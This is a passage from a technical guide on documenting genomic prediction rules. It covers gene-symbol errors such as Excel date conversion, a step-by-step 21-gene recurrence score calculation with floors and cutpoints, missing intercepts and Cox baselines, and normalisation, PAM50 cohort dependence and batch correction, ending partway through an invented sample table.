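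The committee has started to mark symbols that it does not expect to change again. By late 2025 it had marked the symbols of 3,524 of the 19,294 protein-coding genes (18 percent), starting with genes that cause disease. Most of the other symbols are not in danger of changing, but nobody has promised to keep them.

The 21-gene score has gone through several of these changes since 2004. Its developers used the names STK15, survivin, stromelysin 3 and CEGP1 for genes now listed as AURKA, BIRC5, MMP11 and SCUBE2. One of the five reference genes is RPLP0, which ends in a zero. *Comprehensive Association Analysis of 21-Gene Recurrence Score and Obesity* prints it with a capital O, and *Prognostic Discrimination Using a 70-Gene Signature* prints it as RLPL0. A biologist will recognize these as misprints, but a script that looks up genes by symbol will find only four of the five reference genes and,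 unless its author added a check, will average those four without warning.

*HGNChelper* (Oh, Abdelnabi et al., 2022) measured how quickly gene symbols go out of date. It compared the symbols in 2,044 annotation files for microarrays and other platforms, taken from the public archive Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), with the current official list. About 3 percent were invalid in recent files, around 20 percent in files from 2010, and 30 to 40 percent in files from 2002 and 2003. Most of the invalid symbols were probably correct when written. The paper's software, which looks up old names and repairs common damage, raised the share of valid symbols across all files from 79 to 92 percent.

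Software can't correct an old gene name that is now the approved symbol of another gene. For example, FHL1 is an approved gene symbol and also an old alias of a different gene, CFH. If a paper used FHL1 to mean CFH, the software will accept it as valid and the reader will measure the wrong gene, unless the paper also gave the chromosome or an ID.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Spreadsheets can also corrupt identifiers. Excel converts the gene symbols SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar. It also converts some laboratory identifiers to very large numbers, such as 2310009E13 to 2.31E+13. Biologists first described these errors in 2004.

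Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, counted how often such errors are published. Their scripts downloaded 35,175 supplementary Excel files from 18 journals, published from 2005 to 2015. If the first 20 rows of a column contained at least five gene symbols, the scripts treated the column as a gene list and searched all of it for dates and converted numbers. The team then checked every flagged file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6 percent) had errors. In GEO, 228 of 574 files (39.7 percent) had errors.

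Ziemann and three colleagues repeated the exercise five years later to see whether the publicity had helped. In *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), they screened genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical articles. Of the 11,117 papers with gene lists in Excel, 3,436 (30.9 percent) had errors. The yearly rate stayed between 28 and 33 percent, with no sign of improvement after 2016.

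The second survey covered far more journals than the first, and its scripts also looked for five-digit numbers, so the rise from 19.6 to 30.9 percent does not mean that authors got more careless. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so reformatting a damaged column as text turns 1-Mar into a number such as 42430 (1 March 2016), or 42795 if the gene was typed in a year later. Abeysooriya and colleagues found such numbers in 340 of 2,160 affected files and considered them common enough to account for the gap between the surveys. But removing 16 percent of the affected papers would lower the rate only to about 26 percent, so the wider choice of journals must explain the rest.

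These rates are for gene lists of every kind, and long lists are much more likely to contain a vulnerable name. The HGNC has renamed 27 human genes because of Excel, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. A signature of 21 genes drawn at random from all the protein-coding ones would include at least one of the 27 about 3 percent of the time, and a list of 500 would about half the time. So published signatures probably contain these errors less often than the surveys suggest, while the full expression tables that readers need for refitting probably contain them more often.

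A second identifier lets the reader look up the original name of a damaged entry. Without one, some names cannot be recovered, because Excel converts the names of different genes, such as MARCH1 and MARC1, to the same date, 1-Mar. Of the 987 damaged files in the 2016 survey, 166 had no other identifier.

MARCH1 is now MARCHF1 and SEPT1 is SEPTIN1, but the new names don't help with existing files or most other species. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) reported that Microsoft had given all Excel users the option to turn off the conversion. The conversion is on by default, though, and Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* warns that Excel may still turn entries with a hyphen, such as JAN-1, into dates. Plain text files are safer, but a reader who opens an intact one in Excel and saves it again can damage it in the same way. Sorting the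 symbol column before publication takes a minute and brings any dates to the top.

### The 21-gene score, step by step

Besides the right inputs, readers need the scoring rule: every weight and constant, any transformation or limit, the formula that combines partial scores, the cutpoints, and instructions for missing inputs. Omitting the combination formula alone made the Duke group's multi-drug predictions impossible to follow. In 2004, Paik and colleagues published every part of the rule for the recurrence score behind Oncotype DX.

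The scoring rule first puts each gene on a common scale. It averages the RT-PCR cycles (copying rounds) of the five reference genes, subtracts the gene's own cycles and adds 10. If the reference genes average 28 cycles and GRB7 needs 31, GRB7 gets 28 − 31 + 10 = 7. A gene as active as the reference genes gets 10.

Thirteen of the 16 cancer genes then go into four groups, and the other three count individually. Two of the groups have a floor, a minimum value that replaces anything lower. The table shows the calculation for an invented patient.

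| Part | Formula | This patient | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRB7 group | 0.9 × GRB7 + 0.1 × HER2, at least 8 | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.2, raised to 8 | 0.47 | 3.76 |
| Oestrogen receptor group | (0.8 × ER + 1.2 × PGR + BCL2 + SCUBE2) / 4 | (8 + 9.6 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 8.9 | −0.34 | −3.03 |
| Proliferation group | (BIRC5 + MKI67 + MYBL2 + CCNB1 + AURKA) / 5, at least 6.5 | (5 + 6 + 5.5 + 6.5 + 6) / 5 = 5.8, raised to 6.5 | 1.04 | 6.76 |
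| Invasion group | (CTSL2 + MMP11) / 2 | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| CD68 | | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GSTM1 | | 6 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| BAG1 | | 8 | −0.07 | −0.56 |

The contributions add up to an unscaled score of 7.55. Subtracting 6.7 and multiplying by 20 gives 17. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100. With the original cutpoint of 18, this patient is at low risk.

Without the floors, the unscaled score would be 6.45, the rescaled score would be −5, and the patient would get a 0. Most of that difference comes from the proliferation group, which has by far the largest weight. Schildgen and colleagues, whose hospital laboratory in Cologne tried to rebuild the test, complained that nobody had explained the floors in detail. Readers need the floor values to rebuild the test, even if the reasons for them aren't explained.

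They also found a mistake in the published rescaling. The 2004 paper applied the limits to the unscaled score, giving 0 if that score is below 0, 100 if it is above 100, and the result of the formula in between. Taken literally, an unscaled score of 5 gives −34 and one of 12 gives 106. One of the company's patents corrected this in 2006, but another repeated the error in 2014. *Discordance in 21-gene recurrence scores between paired breast cancer samples* (Bernhardt, Dasari and colleagues, 2020) copied it again. Most people will guess what the developers meant, but anyone who programs the formula as printed can get scores below 0 or above 100.

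### What the missing 10 did in Cologne

Bernhardt and colleagues did state the added 10, and its omission from two of the three normalisations that the Cologne laboratory tried probably explains the strangest feature of the Cologne results. One of the two subtracted the reference average from the gene's cycles, and the other did the reverse. In its discussion section, the laboratory treats a value of 0 on the published scale as the result of equal readings for the gene and the reference genes, but by the rule above, equal readings give 10.

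Without the 10, the values cluster around zero, so the GRB7 and proliferation groups fall below their floors in practically every patient and the rule raises them to 8 and 6.5. Those two groups alone then contribute 3.76 + 6.76 = 10.52, which rescales to 76. The remaining genes move each patient's score somewhat above or below 76, and reversing the subtraction moves it about as far in the other direction.

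The laboratory's own table fits this closely. Its patients scored 59 one way and 94 the other, 65 and 88, or 73 and 80, and for nearly every patient the two scores add up to about 153, twice 76.4. The third normalisation did include the 10 but added it to a power of two, and most patients scored 0 or 100.

Omitting the constant 10 can explain the high scores and some of the lost correlation with the official scores, because without it the two most heavily weighted parts of the formula did not vary. Adding 10 would not have supplied the proliferation genes that the kit missed in six samples, so the omission can't explain everything.

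The formula that Bernhardt and colleagues printed is also incomplete, because it leaves AURKA out of the proliferation group and has no floors. They scored 25 pairs of samples, each pair from one tumour, and found that the two scores differed more in younger women. This was mainly because of the proliferation and HER2 (GRB7) groups, the two that have floors in the original rule. A floor hides any variation below it, so a version without floors should show larger differences between paired samples than the commercial test would. If they ran the formula as printed, some of their result may come from the missing floors.

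### When an input is missing

Laboratories often can't measure every gene, and groups that rebuilt the 21-gene score have handled this differently. *Computational approaches to support comparative analysis of multiparametric tests* dropped CTSL2 because no sample had it above the background level. It used the background level as a minimum for GSTM1, which was below background in about half the samples. In *Evaluation of the 12-Gene Molecular Score and the 21-Gene Recurrence Score*, one data set had no MYBL2. The researchers also set their own proliferation threshold from the 80th percentile of patients with oestrogen receptor-positive tumours, because the score's floor of 6.5 doesn't apply to a microarray's scale. The formula in *Prognostic Discrimination Using a 70-Gene Signature* omits CD68, GSTM1 and BAG1.

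The invented patient shows how much room this leaves. Everything stays the same as in the table above except for one detail.

| Change to the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| CTSL2 missing, MMP11 stands for the invasion group | 23 |
| CTSL2 missing and entered as 0 | 13 |
| CD68, GSTM1 and BAG1 left out | 30 |
| Both floors left out | 0 |
| Floors kept, but 10 not added in normalising | 85 |

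Although CTSL2 has one of the smallest weights in the formula, the two obvious ways of scoring a sample without it give results 10 points apart, on opposite sides of the original cutpoint. A paper should therefore state the lowest reading that counts as a measurement, the value that replaces any lower reading, and the point at which the laboratory should not issue a score.

### Cutpoints need a version

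The formula has stayed the same since 2004, but the classes, which originally had cutpoints of 18 and 31, have changed. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of TAILORx, a trial that included 9,719 women with early breast cancer. The trial used a middle group of 11 to 25 and randomly assigned the women in it to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy.

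For women over 50 with scores below 26, hormone therapy alone was no worse than hormone therapy with chemotherapy. Women of 50 or younger got some benefit from chemotherapy if they scored 16 to 25, as 46 percent of that age group did. The patient with a score of 17 was therefore at low risk by the original classes but is in the middle group by the trial's. Whether she could benefit from chemotherapy depends on her age, which the formula doesn't use. A later trial enrolled women with scores of 25 or less whose cancer had reached one to three lymph nodes, according to the reference list in Exact Sciences' *Your personalized Breast Recurrence Score® report*.

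Other researchers have used still other cutpoints, some evidently by accident. *Prognostic Discrimination Using a 70-Gene Signature* cites the original cutpoints but starts the intermediate class at 19. The classes in *Comprehensive Association Analysis of 21-Gene Recurrence Score and Obesity* overlap, so scores of 11 and 25 each belong to two classes. *Differentiating HER2-low and HER2-zero tumors with 21-gene multigene assay* has only two classes, split at 25. The table shows how the different cutpoints classify three patients.

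| Classes | Score 11 | Score 18 | Score 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: under 18, 18–30, 31 and over | low | intermediate | intermediate |
| *Prognostic Discrimination*: 0–18, 19–30, 31–100 | low | low | intermediate |
| TAILORx: 0–10, 11–25, 26 and over | middle | middle | middle |
| Obesity study: ≤11, 11–25, ≥25 | low or intermediate | intermediate | intermediate or high |
| HER2-low study: ≤25, over 25 | low | low | low |

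If a paper reports only "low risk", readers can't tell which of these cutoffs it used, and nobody can pool its patients with those of another study. If it also gives the scores, readers can reclassify the patients under any scheme. The paper should also state its rounding rule, because a computed score of 17.6 is low unrounded but intermediate when rounded to 18, and an unrounded 30.4 fits none of the original classes.

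Some cutpoints depend on other facts about the patient. A different breast cancer test, PAM50, also gives a risk score from 0 to 100. In *Sample Preparation Approach Influences PAM50 Risk of Recurrence Score*, a score of 45 is intermediate risk if the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes and high risk if it has reached one to three. If it has reached four or more, the patient is at high risk whatever the score.

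The US National Cancer Institute drew up a checklist for predictors that will guide treatment in trials it supports. *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* (McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues, 2013) explains that the preprocessing, algorithm and cutpoints must be locked down and identical to the versions for which the developers made their performance claims. An accuracy figure applies only to the cutpoints used to calculate it. The simplest way to keep the two together is to give the whole rule a version number and change it whenever a cutpoint changes, even if the weights stay the same.

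### What a missing intercept costs

The two-gene predictor at the start of this section has weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and an intercept of −2. For a patient whose preprocessed inputs are 2 and 1, the sum s is −2 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.9, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.29. A reader who has only the weights will probably leave out the intercept, get s = 1.1 and report a probability of 0.75.

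Every patient's s is too high by 2, which multiplies the predicted odds of response by exp(2), about 7.4. The ranking and the AUC don't change, but with a cutpoint of 0.5, every patient whose predicted probability should be between 0.12 and 0.50 moves into the wrong class.

A reader can recover a missing intercept from one worked example. If the paper gives this patient's inputs and the probability of 0.29, the log-odds are ln(0.29 / 0.71) = −0.90 and the weighted inputs sum to 1.1, so the intercept is −0.90 − 1.1 = −2.0. Without an example, the reader can choose an intercept that makes the average prediction match the response rate in some group of patients. That gives sensible probabilities for the group, but the result is a new predictor fitted to new data, and the published performance no longer applies to its classes.

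Constants in other kinds of rule deserve the same care. The PAM50 score is 54.769 times a weighted sum that includes a constant of 0.8826. Omitting the constant lowers every patient's score by 48 points on a scale that ends at 100. *Sample Preparation Approach Influences PAM50 Risk of Recurrence Score* prints the constant and all the weights. But four of the six inputs are correlations between the patient's expression profile and standard profiles for four types of breast cancer, so readers also need those standard profiles to calculate the score.

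### Baseline risk in survival models

Many cancer predictors estimate the time until something happens, such as a relapse, and not a yes or no. Most of them use the Cox model. It has no intercept, and in its place it has a baseline survival curve, S₀(t), the share of patients still free of the event at time t when all inputs are zero. For any other patient:

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(s), where s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

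The weights alone give only relative risk. A patient with s = 0.7 has about twice the baseline hazard, because exp(0.7) is 2.01. If 95 percent of baseline patients are free of relapse after ten years, this patient's risk of relapse by then is 10 percent. If 80 percent are, it is 36 percent. Papers often print a table of weights or hazard ratios without a baseline, so a reader can rank patients but can't calculate any patient's risk.

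The curve can mislead readers because many programs compute it for a patient with average inputs rather than one whose inputs are all zero. Suppose the average s in the training set was 0.5 and the printed 95 percent refers to that average patient. The reader should then use 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in the formula, which gives a risk of 6 percent instead of 10. Authors can prevent this confusion by printing S₀ at one or two useful times, such as five and ten years, together with the input values it refers to.

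The baseline is also specific to a group of patients and their treatment. The recurrence score is a number from 0 to 100 that does not include a baseline, and its developers estimated ten-year risks separately, from trial patients' records. Among women with oestrogen receptor-positive tumours in a California health plan, those in the low-risk class had a 2.8 percent chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years if they took the hormone drug tamoxifen, and 6.2 percent if they did not. Both groups had scores in the same range, so a paper that converts scores into percentages has to state which patients the percentages came from and what treatment they received.

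## Documenting normalisation and other preprocessing

A reader with the right weights can still misclassify a patient by centring on the mean of local patients instead of the training set mean. For example, a one-gene rule might class a patient as high if the gene's standardised value (the reading minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) is above 0. If a patient's log expression is 8, a hospital that standardises against its own cohort, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, gets +1 and classes the patient as high. Another hospital, whose cohort has a mean of 9 and the same standard deviation, gets −1 and classes the same patient as low.

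Which hospital is right depends on why the means differ. If the second hospital's scanner reads everything 2 units too bright, its 8 should be a 6, and "low" is correct. If the scanners agree and the second hospital treats more patients in whom the gene is active, an 8 means the same in both places and "low" is wrong. Subtracting the cohort's mean removes both kinds of difference, and nobody can tell from the readings alone which kind was present.

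With frozen parameters, such as a training mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 8 becomes +0.5 at every hospital. This works if the machines are alike, but it does not correct for a scanner that reads too bright. Normalising each cohort separately works if the patients are alike.

The choice of normalisation software also affects a predictor's scores, even on identical raw data. *Validation of In Vitro Trained Transcriptomic Radiosensitivity Signatures in Clinical Cohorts* computed a published index of how well tumours respond to radiotherapy, which runs roughly from 0 to 1, from data normalised with three standard microarray algorithms, MAS5, RMA and IRON. The average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, but for individual patients the 95 percent limits of agreement between MAS5 and IRON ran from −0.26 to 0.14. The study concluded that users should expect discrepancies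 above 20 percent if they normalise with a different algorithm from the one used in training.

In 25 of the 30 random forest papers that Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed, the data needed complex preprocessing before the prediction rule could be derived.

### What to publish for each step

| Step | Purpose | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filters | Remove unreliable samples and genes | Every threshold; the samples and genes removed; what to do with a new patient who fails |
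| Background correction | Subtract signal that does not come from the gene | Method and program; the lowest value allowed after subtraction |
| Log transform | Put readings on a scale of doublings | Base; any constant added before taking the logarithm |
| Reference-gene normalisation | Remove differences in the amount of RNA | The reference genes; how to average them; the full formula, with its constants |
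| Quantile normalisation | Give every sample the same spread of values | The reference distribution; the list of genes ranked |
| Centring and scaling | Put genes on a common scale | The centre and spread of each gene; the samples they come from |
| Batch correction | Remove differences between laboratories or runs | Method and settings; each sample's batch; the estimated adjustments |
| Imputation | Fill in missing values | Method; the fixed values or training data it draws on |

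Authors also have to give the order of the steps. Suppose two probes for one gene read 100 and 10,000. Averaging them and then taking the base-2 logarithm gives 12.3, but taking the logarithms first and then averaging gives 10.0.

**Quality filters.** Laboratories often use a score called the RNA Integrity Number to reject samples whose RNA has broken down. McShane and colleagues note that the score is generally considered valid for frozen tissue, but that experts disagree about its value for tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin, so authors should report the tissue type with the threshold. A gene filter such as "keep genes detected in at least 20 percent of samples" can keep different genes in different hospitals, so authors should publish the resulting gene list as well as the rule.

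Background correction matters most for weakly active genes. If the background is 100, subtracting it reduces a strong reading of 300 to 200, which lowers its base-2 logarithm from 8.2 to 7.6. A weak reading of 120 becomes 20, and its logarithm falls from 6.9 to 4.3.

**Log transform.** Zero has no logarithm, so researchers add a small constant to RNA sequencing values before taking logs. Eriksson, Marzouka and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of rule-based and centroid single-sample multiclass predictors for transcriptomic classification*, used breast cancer data with 0.1 added and bladder cancer data with 1 added. On a base-2 scale, a gene with no detected RNA has a value of −3.3 if the constant is 0.1 and 0 if it is 1. If the gene has a weight of 0.8, this difference changes the predictor's score by 2.7.

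**Quantile normalisation.** The program ranks a sample's genes and replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a reference distribution. If a patient's three genes read 4, 10 and 7, and the reference distribution is 3, 6, 11, the readings become 3, 11 and 6. A user who has no copy of the reference will build one by averaging the ranked values of the local cohort. If that gives 2, 5, 8, the same patient gets 2, 8 and 5. For 20,000 genes the reference is a column of 20,000 numbers, which fits easily in a supplementary file. RMA includes this step and then combines the probes for each gene using a model fitted to all the chips in the collection, so a frozen version also needs the fitted probe values.

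**Centring and scaling.** "We scaled the data" can mean several things. The genefu package, which many researchers use for breast cancer subtypes, offers a scaling that sets a gene's 2.5th percentile to 0 and its 97.5th percentile to 1. With this scaling, a reading of 8 becomes 0.50 in a cohort where those percentiles are 4 and 12, but 0.33 in one where they are 6 and 12. The package contains one model with this scaling and another with the same gene profiles and no scaling, so a reader who knows only the package name cannot tell which values went into the predictor.

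**Batch correction.** Researchers can choose among many batch-correction methods, and different methods produce different corrected data. *Epitranscriptomic analysis reveals clinical and molecular signatures in glioblastoma* compared five on the same 92 samples. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* plotted data from 20 alcoholics and 19 healthy controls, measured in two batches, after each of three corrections. The widely used ComBat brought the centres of the two batches together, but the clouds of points kept their different shapes and did not fully overlap. The study's own method made them overlap almost completely.

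Authors should also state which patient characteristics they gave the program. ComBat can take a list of characteristics whose effects it should preserve. If the diagnosis is on the list, the adjustment uses the answer that the predictor is supposed to find, and nobody can repeat the adjustment for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. In the retracted cancer microbiome study, normalisation introduced information about the diagnosis into the data.

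**Imputation.** Random forests cannot score a patient with a missing input. Eriksson and colleagues solved this by storing the training data inside the predictor. When a gene is missing, their program finds the five most similar training samples and fills in the most common value among them. Without the training data, the released predictor could not score patients with missing genes.

### How much the other patients matter

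Researchers have studied dependence on the cohort most closely in PAM50, which sorts breast tumours into five subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. Each subtype has a centroid, the average profile of 50 genes in typical tumours of that subtype. The program ranks the 50 genes in a patient's tumour by activity and picks the subtype whose centroid has the most similar ranking.

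The developers centred each gene in their training data before computing the centroids, so users usually centre theirs too. Centring changes the ranking of genes within a tumour because it subtracts a different mean from each gene. Suppose a tumour has expression values of 10 for gene A and 8 for gene B. In a cohort where the genes average 11 and 6, the centred values are −1 and 2, so gene B now ranks above gene A.

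*Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures* (Patil, 2016) describes an experiment that Patil and three colleagues published in 2015. They took data from 198 breast cancer patients in one study, rescaled it all together and assigned each patient a PAM50 subtype. Then they drew random groups of 2 to 120 of the same patients, rescaled each group's data separately and assigned the subtypes again. In small groups, many patients changed subtype.

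The team also drew groups of 40 and varied the share of tumours without oestrogen receptors from none to all. Agreement with the original subtypes was close to its highest when the share was near 32 percent, as in the full set, and fell as the share moved away from that. Leek (2015), a member of the team, reports in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* that up to about 30 percent of predictions changed. This figure measures instability rather than error, because the original subtypes also depend on the full set's mix of patients.

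Zhao, Rødland and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups*, could measure error because they used the 139 tumours that had originally defined the PAM50 subtypes. When they centred a subset of 75 tumours, only 15 percent of which had oestrogen receptors, 25 were assigned the wrong subtype. In cohorts made up of a single subtype, only 17 to 33 percent of tumours were classified correctly. Of 57 basal-like tumours, the program classified 12 correctly and labelled 33 as luminal. Centring a single-subtype cohort removes the features its tumours share, which are the ones that define the subtype. Across a range of mixtures, ordinary centring did well only when 50 to 80 percent of the tumours had oestrogen receptors.

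This happens with ESR1, the gene for the receptor. Its median in the training cohort was 1.68, and only a fifth of the receptor-positive tumours in that cohort fell below it. Zhao and colleagues also had a Norwegian cohort of 48 tumours, all receptor-positive, with a median of 3.34. Subtracting 3.34 gives half of these tumours a negative value. A tumour with a reading of 2.5 would get −0.84 and appear to have few receptors.

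To correct this, they subtracted 1.3, the value that cuts off the lowest fifth of the Norwegian cohort. The same tumour then gets +1.2. This kind of centring reduced the errors in the subset of 75 from 25 to 4. The test favoured the method because the percentiles came from the same cohort as the tumours. The method also requires a cohort whose composition the user knows, so it doesn't help a doctor with one patient.

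### Describing a cohort normalisation

Many researchers have already normalised their patients against one another, and they can at least report exactly how. *Programmed death‐ligand 1 gene expression is a prognostic marker* is a good example. It describes drawing a subset with 114 receptor-positive tumours for every 77 receptor-negative ones, to match the PAM50 training set, and centring all tumours on the subset's medians. The researchers repeated this 100 times and gave each tumour its most frequent subtype, but left it unclassified if its correlation with every centroid was below 0.1. *Molecular subtyping of breast cancer intrinsic taxonomy* used the same limit and named the settings of its bias-adjustment program.

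*Identification of a nuclear transcriptional module associated with ERα and E2F/FOXM1 signaling* says that the PAM50 algorithm normalised, centred and scaled the data for the study's 65 samples. This description doesn't specify whether the algorithm centred on the mean or the median, or how it scaled the genes.

A description of a procedure, however complete, lets others repeat it only on the same cohort. To classify another tumour the same way, they need the numbers the procedure produced. For PAM50, those are 50 medians, or 5,000 if the procedure used 100 subsets.

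Predictors that use other kinds of measurement have the same gap. DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on DNA, affects which genes are active. *MethCORR infers gene expression from DNA methylation* estimated gene activity from these tags and used the estimates to sort lung tumours into known subtypes. The published centroids covered 509 genes, of which 474 were available, and the researchers centred each gene's estimate on its median across the cohort. To classify another lung tumour from its methylation, someone would need the list of those 474 genes and their medians.

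### One case at a time

The National Cancer Institute's checklist requires evidence that a predictor's algorithm can be "applied to one case at a time". In their commentary, McShane and colleagues explain that a laboratory should be able to carry out every step on one specimen regardless of the others it is processing. Patients join a trial over months or years, so a laboratory can't wait for a full cohort before classifying the first patient, or revise that patient's class when the fiftieth arrives. Centring on the cohort and ordinary RMA both fail this criterion, and the Duke predictors, which standardised patients against one another, would have failed it too.

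Developers and reviewers can check in a few minutes whether a patient's score depends on the other patients processed in the same run. They run the whole pipeline from the raw file on one patient alone, then on the same patient together with 20 others. The patient's two scores should be identical.

### Frozen reference distributions

McShane and colleagues describe how to adapt methods such as RMA, which need a group of samples, to one patient at a time. The developers keep a fixed reference set of profiles, and the laboratory adds each new patient's profile to it, runs the normalisation and then removes the profile. The patient's result depends on the reference set rather than on the other patients tested that week.

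This remedy requires a large collection of representative samples from the same kind of machine. Many platforms have no such collection, according to Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014) in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*. The problem is worst for custom chips, which clinical tests often use. Frozen values also become outdated when the manufacturer changes the chip or the laboratory changes its software. McShane and colleagues warn that changing any locked-down step may require a new validation, unless other evidence, such as a side-by-side study of the old and new versions, shows that performance has not declined.

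Staaf, Häkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors of molecular subtype and risk of recurrence*, used data from 7,743 Swedish patients to build their own references for PAM50. They selected patients who matched the original training population in clinical characteristics and used that set to centre every new tumour. Because any one selection is partly arbitrary, they made 100 selections and took a vote across the 100 results to assign the subtype. Few groups have thousands of tumours that one laboratory has measured in the same way.

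### Comparing genes within one sample

Another remedy is to use only comparisons within the patient's own sample, such as "gene A is more active than gene B". If a scanner reads everything twice as bright, both readings double and the result stays the same. The rule needs no means, reference distribution or data from other patients.

Patil and colleagues built a replacement for PAM50 from five such pairs, arranged as a decision tree, and tested it on 6,297 patients from 28 data sets and 15 kinds of microarray. It agreed fairly well with PAM50 on the three major makes of microarray and less well on older ones. Its subtypes differed in survival about as much as PAM50's did.

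The team also tried leaving out the scaling when using PAM50, which already works with ranks. The subtypes then stopped changing with the cohort, as expected. But Zhao and colleagues found that PAM50 made more errors without any centring than with either of their centring methods. The two findings are compatible because the 2015 experiment judged accuracy with a different predictor, which the team had trained to recognise tumour grade, whereas Zhao and colleagues checked PAM50's own subtypes. PAM50's centroids come from centred data, so comparing them with uncentred readings can give a patient the same wrong subtype every time.

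Gene-pair rules can also transfer poorly between platforms, because a different machine may read one gene of a pair higher and the other lower. Eriksson and colleagues tested three gene-pair methods on bladder cancer subtypes, using 397 tumours measured by RNA sequencing and 301 measured on microarrays. AIMS, which other researchers had designed for breast cancer, transferred worst. Trained on the sequencing data, it classified 93 percent of its training tumours correctly but only 53 percent of the microarray tumours. Many of its rules were true for nearly every microarray tumour or false for nearly every one. The other two methods classified 75 to 84 percent correctly, about the same as ordinary centroids or better. Training AIMS on a mixture of both data sets raised its accuracy to between 80 and 91 percent, but the test tumours came from those same two data sets, so this doesn't show how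 it would do on a third platform.

Within-sample rules therefore still need some documentation:

- **The unit.** Suppose gene A is 2,000 letters long and has 200 RNA fragments, and gene B is 500 letters long and has 100. Gene A is ahead on raw counts, but gene B has twice as many fragments per letter. Staaf and colleagues specify the unit, the program that computed it, the version of the gene annotation and the fact that they did not transform the values.
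- **Ties.** Patil and colleagues count a tie as a win for gene A. In RNA sequencing, ties are common because both genes can have a count of zero. Final scores can tie as well. When Eriksson and colleagues sorted 5,044 tumours into 32 cancer types by letting gene pairs vote, between 17 and 574 tumours ended in a tie, depending on the version of the method.
- **Missing genes.** Patil and colleagues fitted separate trees for different patterns of missing pairs. A user needs all of them.

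A gene-pair predictor also depends on the normalisation used to produce its training labels. Staaf and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the subtypes from their 100 reference sets, and it matched those subtypes in 85 percent of new patients. It matched the original AIMS predictor for breast cancer in only 74 percent, even though neither predictor's result for a patient depends on which other patients are in the dataset.

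### Add-on batch correction

Ordinary batch correction moves all the batches towards one another, so adding a new hospital's data changes the training data, and the predictor is no longer locked down. Add-on methods leave the training data and the model unchanged and adjust only the new batch to fit them.

To apply a predictor to a new batch, users need to know how that batch differs from the training data for technical reasons. The most direct way to find out is to measure the same reference material in both. *Batch adjustment by reference alignment (BARA)* compares a simple version of this approach with other methods. For each gene, the simple version subtracts the reference samples' mean in the training set from the training data, and their mean in the new batch from the new data.

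This would settle the disagreement between the two hospitals at the start of this section. If the reference material reads 7 at the first hospital and 9 at the second, the second scanner is too bright, and −1 is the right value for a patient measured at 8 there. If the material reads 7 at both, the difference between the cohorts comes from the patients, and the right value is +1.

Adjusting with reference samples requires every laboratory to run them with every batch, and the supply has to last. The adjustment also adds error because it relies on only a few measurements. If repeated readings of a gene vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean of three reference samples has a standard error of about 0.35, enough to move a patient near the cutpoint into the other class. Developers should publish the reference samples' readings in the training data and state where others can get the material.

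Methods without reference samples estimate the shift from the new patients' data, so they need a group of patients, and a different mix of patients can again look like a difference between machines. They can still be worth using when the machines clearly differ. In the simulations of *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction*, which used microbial data, ComBat raised the AUC across studies markedly for one kind of model and slightly for another. *Evaluation of normalization methods for predicting quantitative phenotypes in metagenomic data analysis* also recommends correcting for batch before prediction, but in tests on 31 data sets of microbial DNA from stool it found no method that was consistently better than the rest, and it advises care with both ComBat and quantile normalisation. If a description leaves out the method, a reader therefore can't fill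 the gap by picking the best one, and the published accuracy holds only for the method the developers used.

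## Publishing sample lists, labels and data splits

Weights and frozen parameters are enough to score a new patient. To refit the predictor or reproduce its AUC, a reader also needs to know which samples the developers used, which patient each sample came from and that patient's outcome. Developers can put this in a sample table, a plain text file with one row for every sample the laboratory measured, including those they left out.

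### The sample table

The table below, from an invented study of two drugs, A and B, contains three faults. According to the paper, the team analysed ten samples from ten patients, six for training and four for testing, with equal numbers of responders and non-responders in each set. A patient counts as a responder if the tumour shrank by at least 30 percent.

| Sample | Patient | Drug | Outcome | Tumour shrank by | Set | Run date | Reason for exclusion |
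|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-101 | P01 | A | responder | 48% | training | 4 March | |
| S-102 | P02 | A | non-responder | 10% | training | 4 March | |
| S-103 | P03 | A | responder | 62% | training | 4 March | |
| S-104 | P04 | B | non-responder | 5% | training | 11 March | |
| S-105 | P05 | B | responder | 35% | training | 11 March | |
| S-106 | P06 | B | non-responder | 0% | training | 11 March | |
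| S-107 | P07 | A | responder | 41% | test | 4 March | |
| S-108 | P03 | A | responder | 62% | test | 4 March | |
| S-109 | P08 | B | non-responder | 38% | test | 11 March | |
| S-110 | P09 | B | non-responder | 12% | test | 11 March | |
| S-111 | P10 | B | not assessed | | none | 11 March | RNA too degraded |

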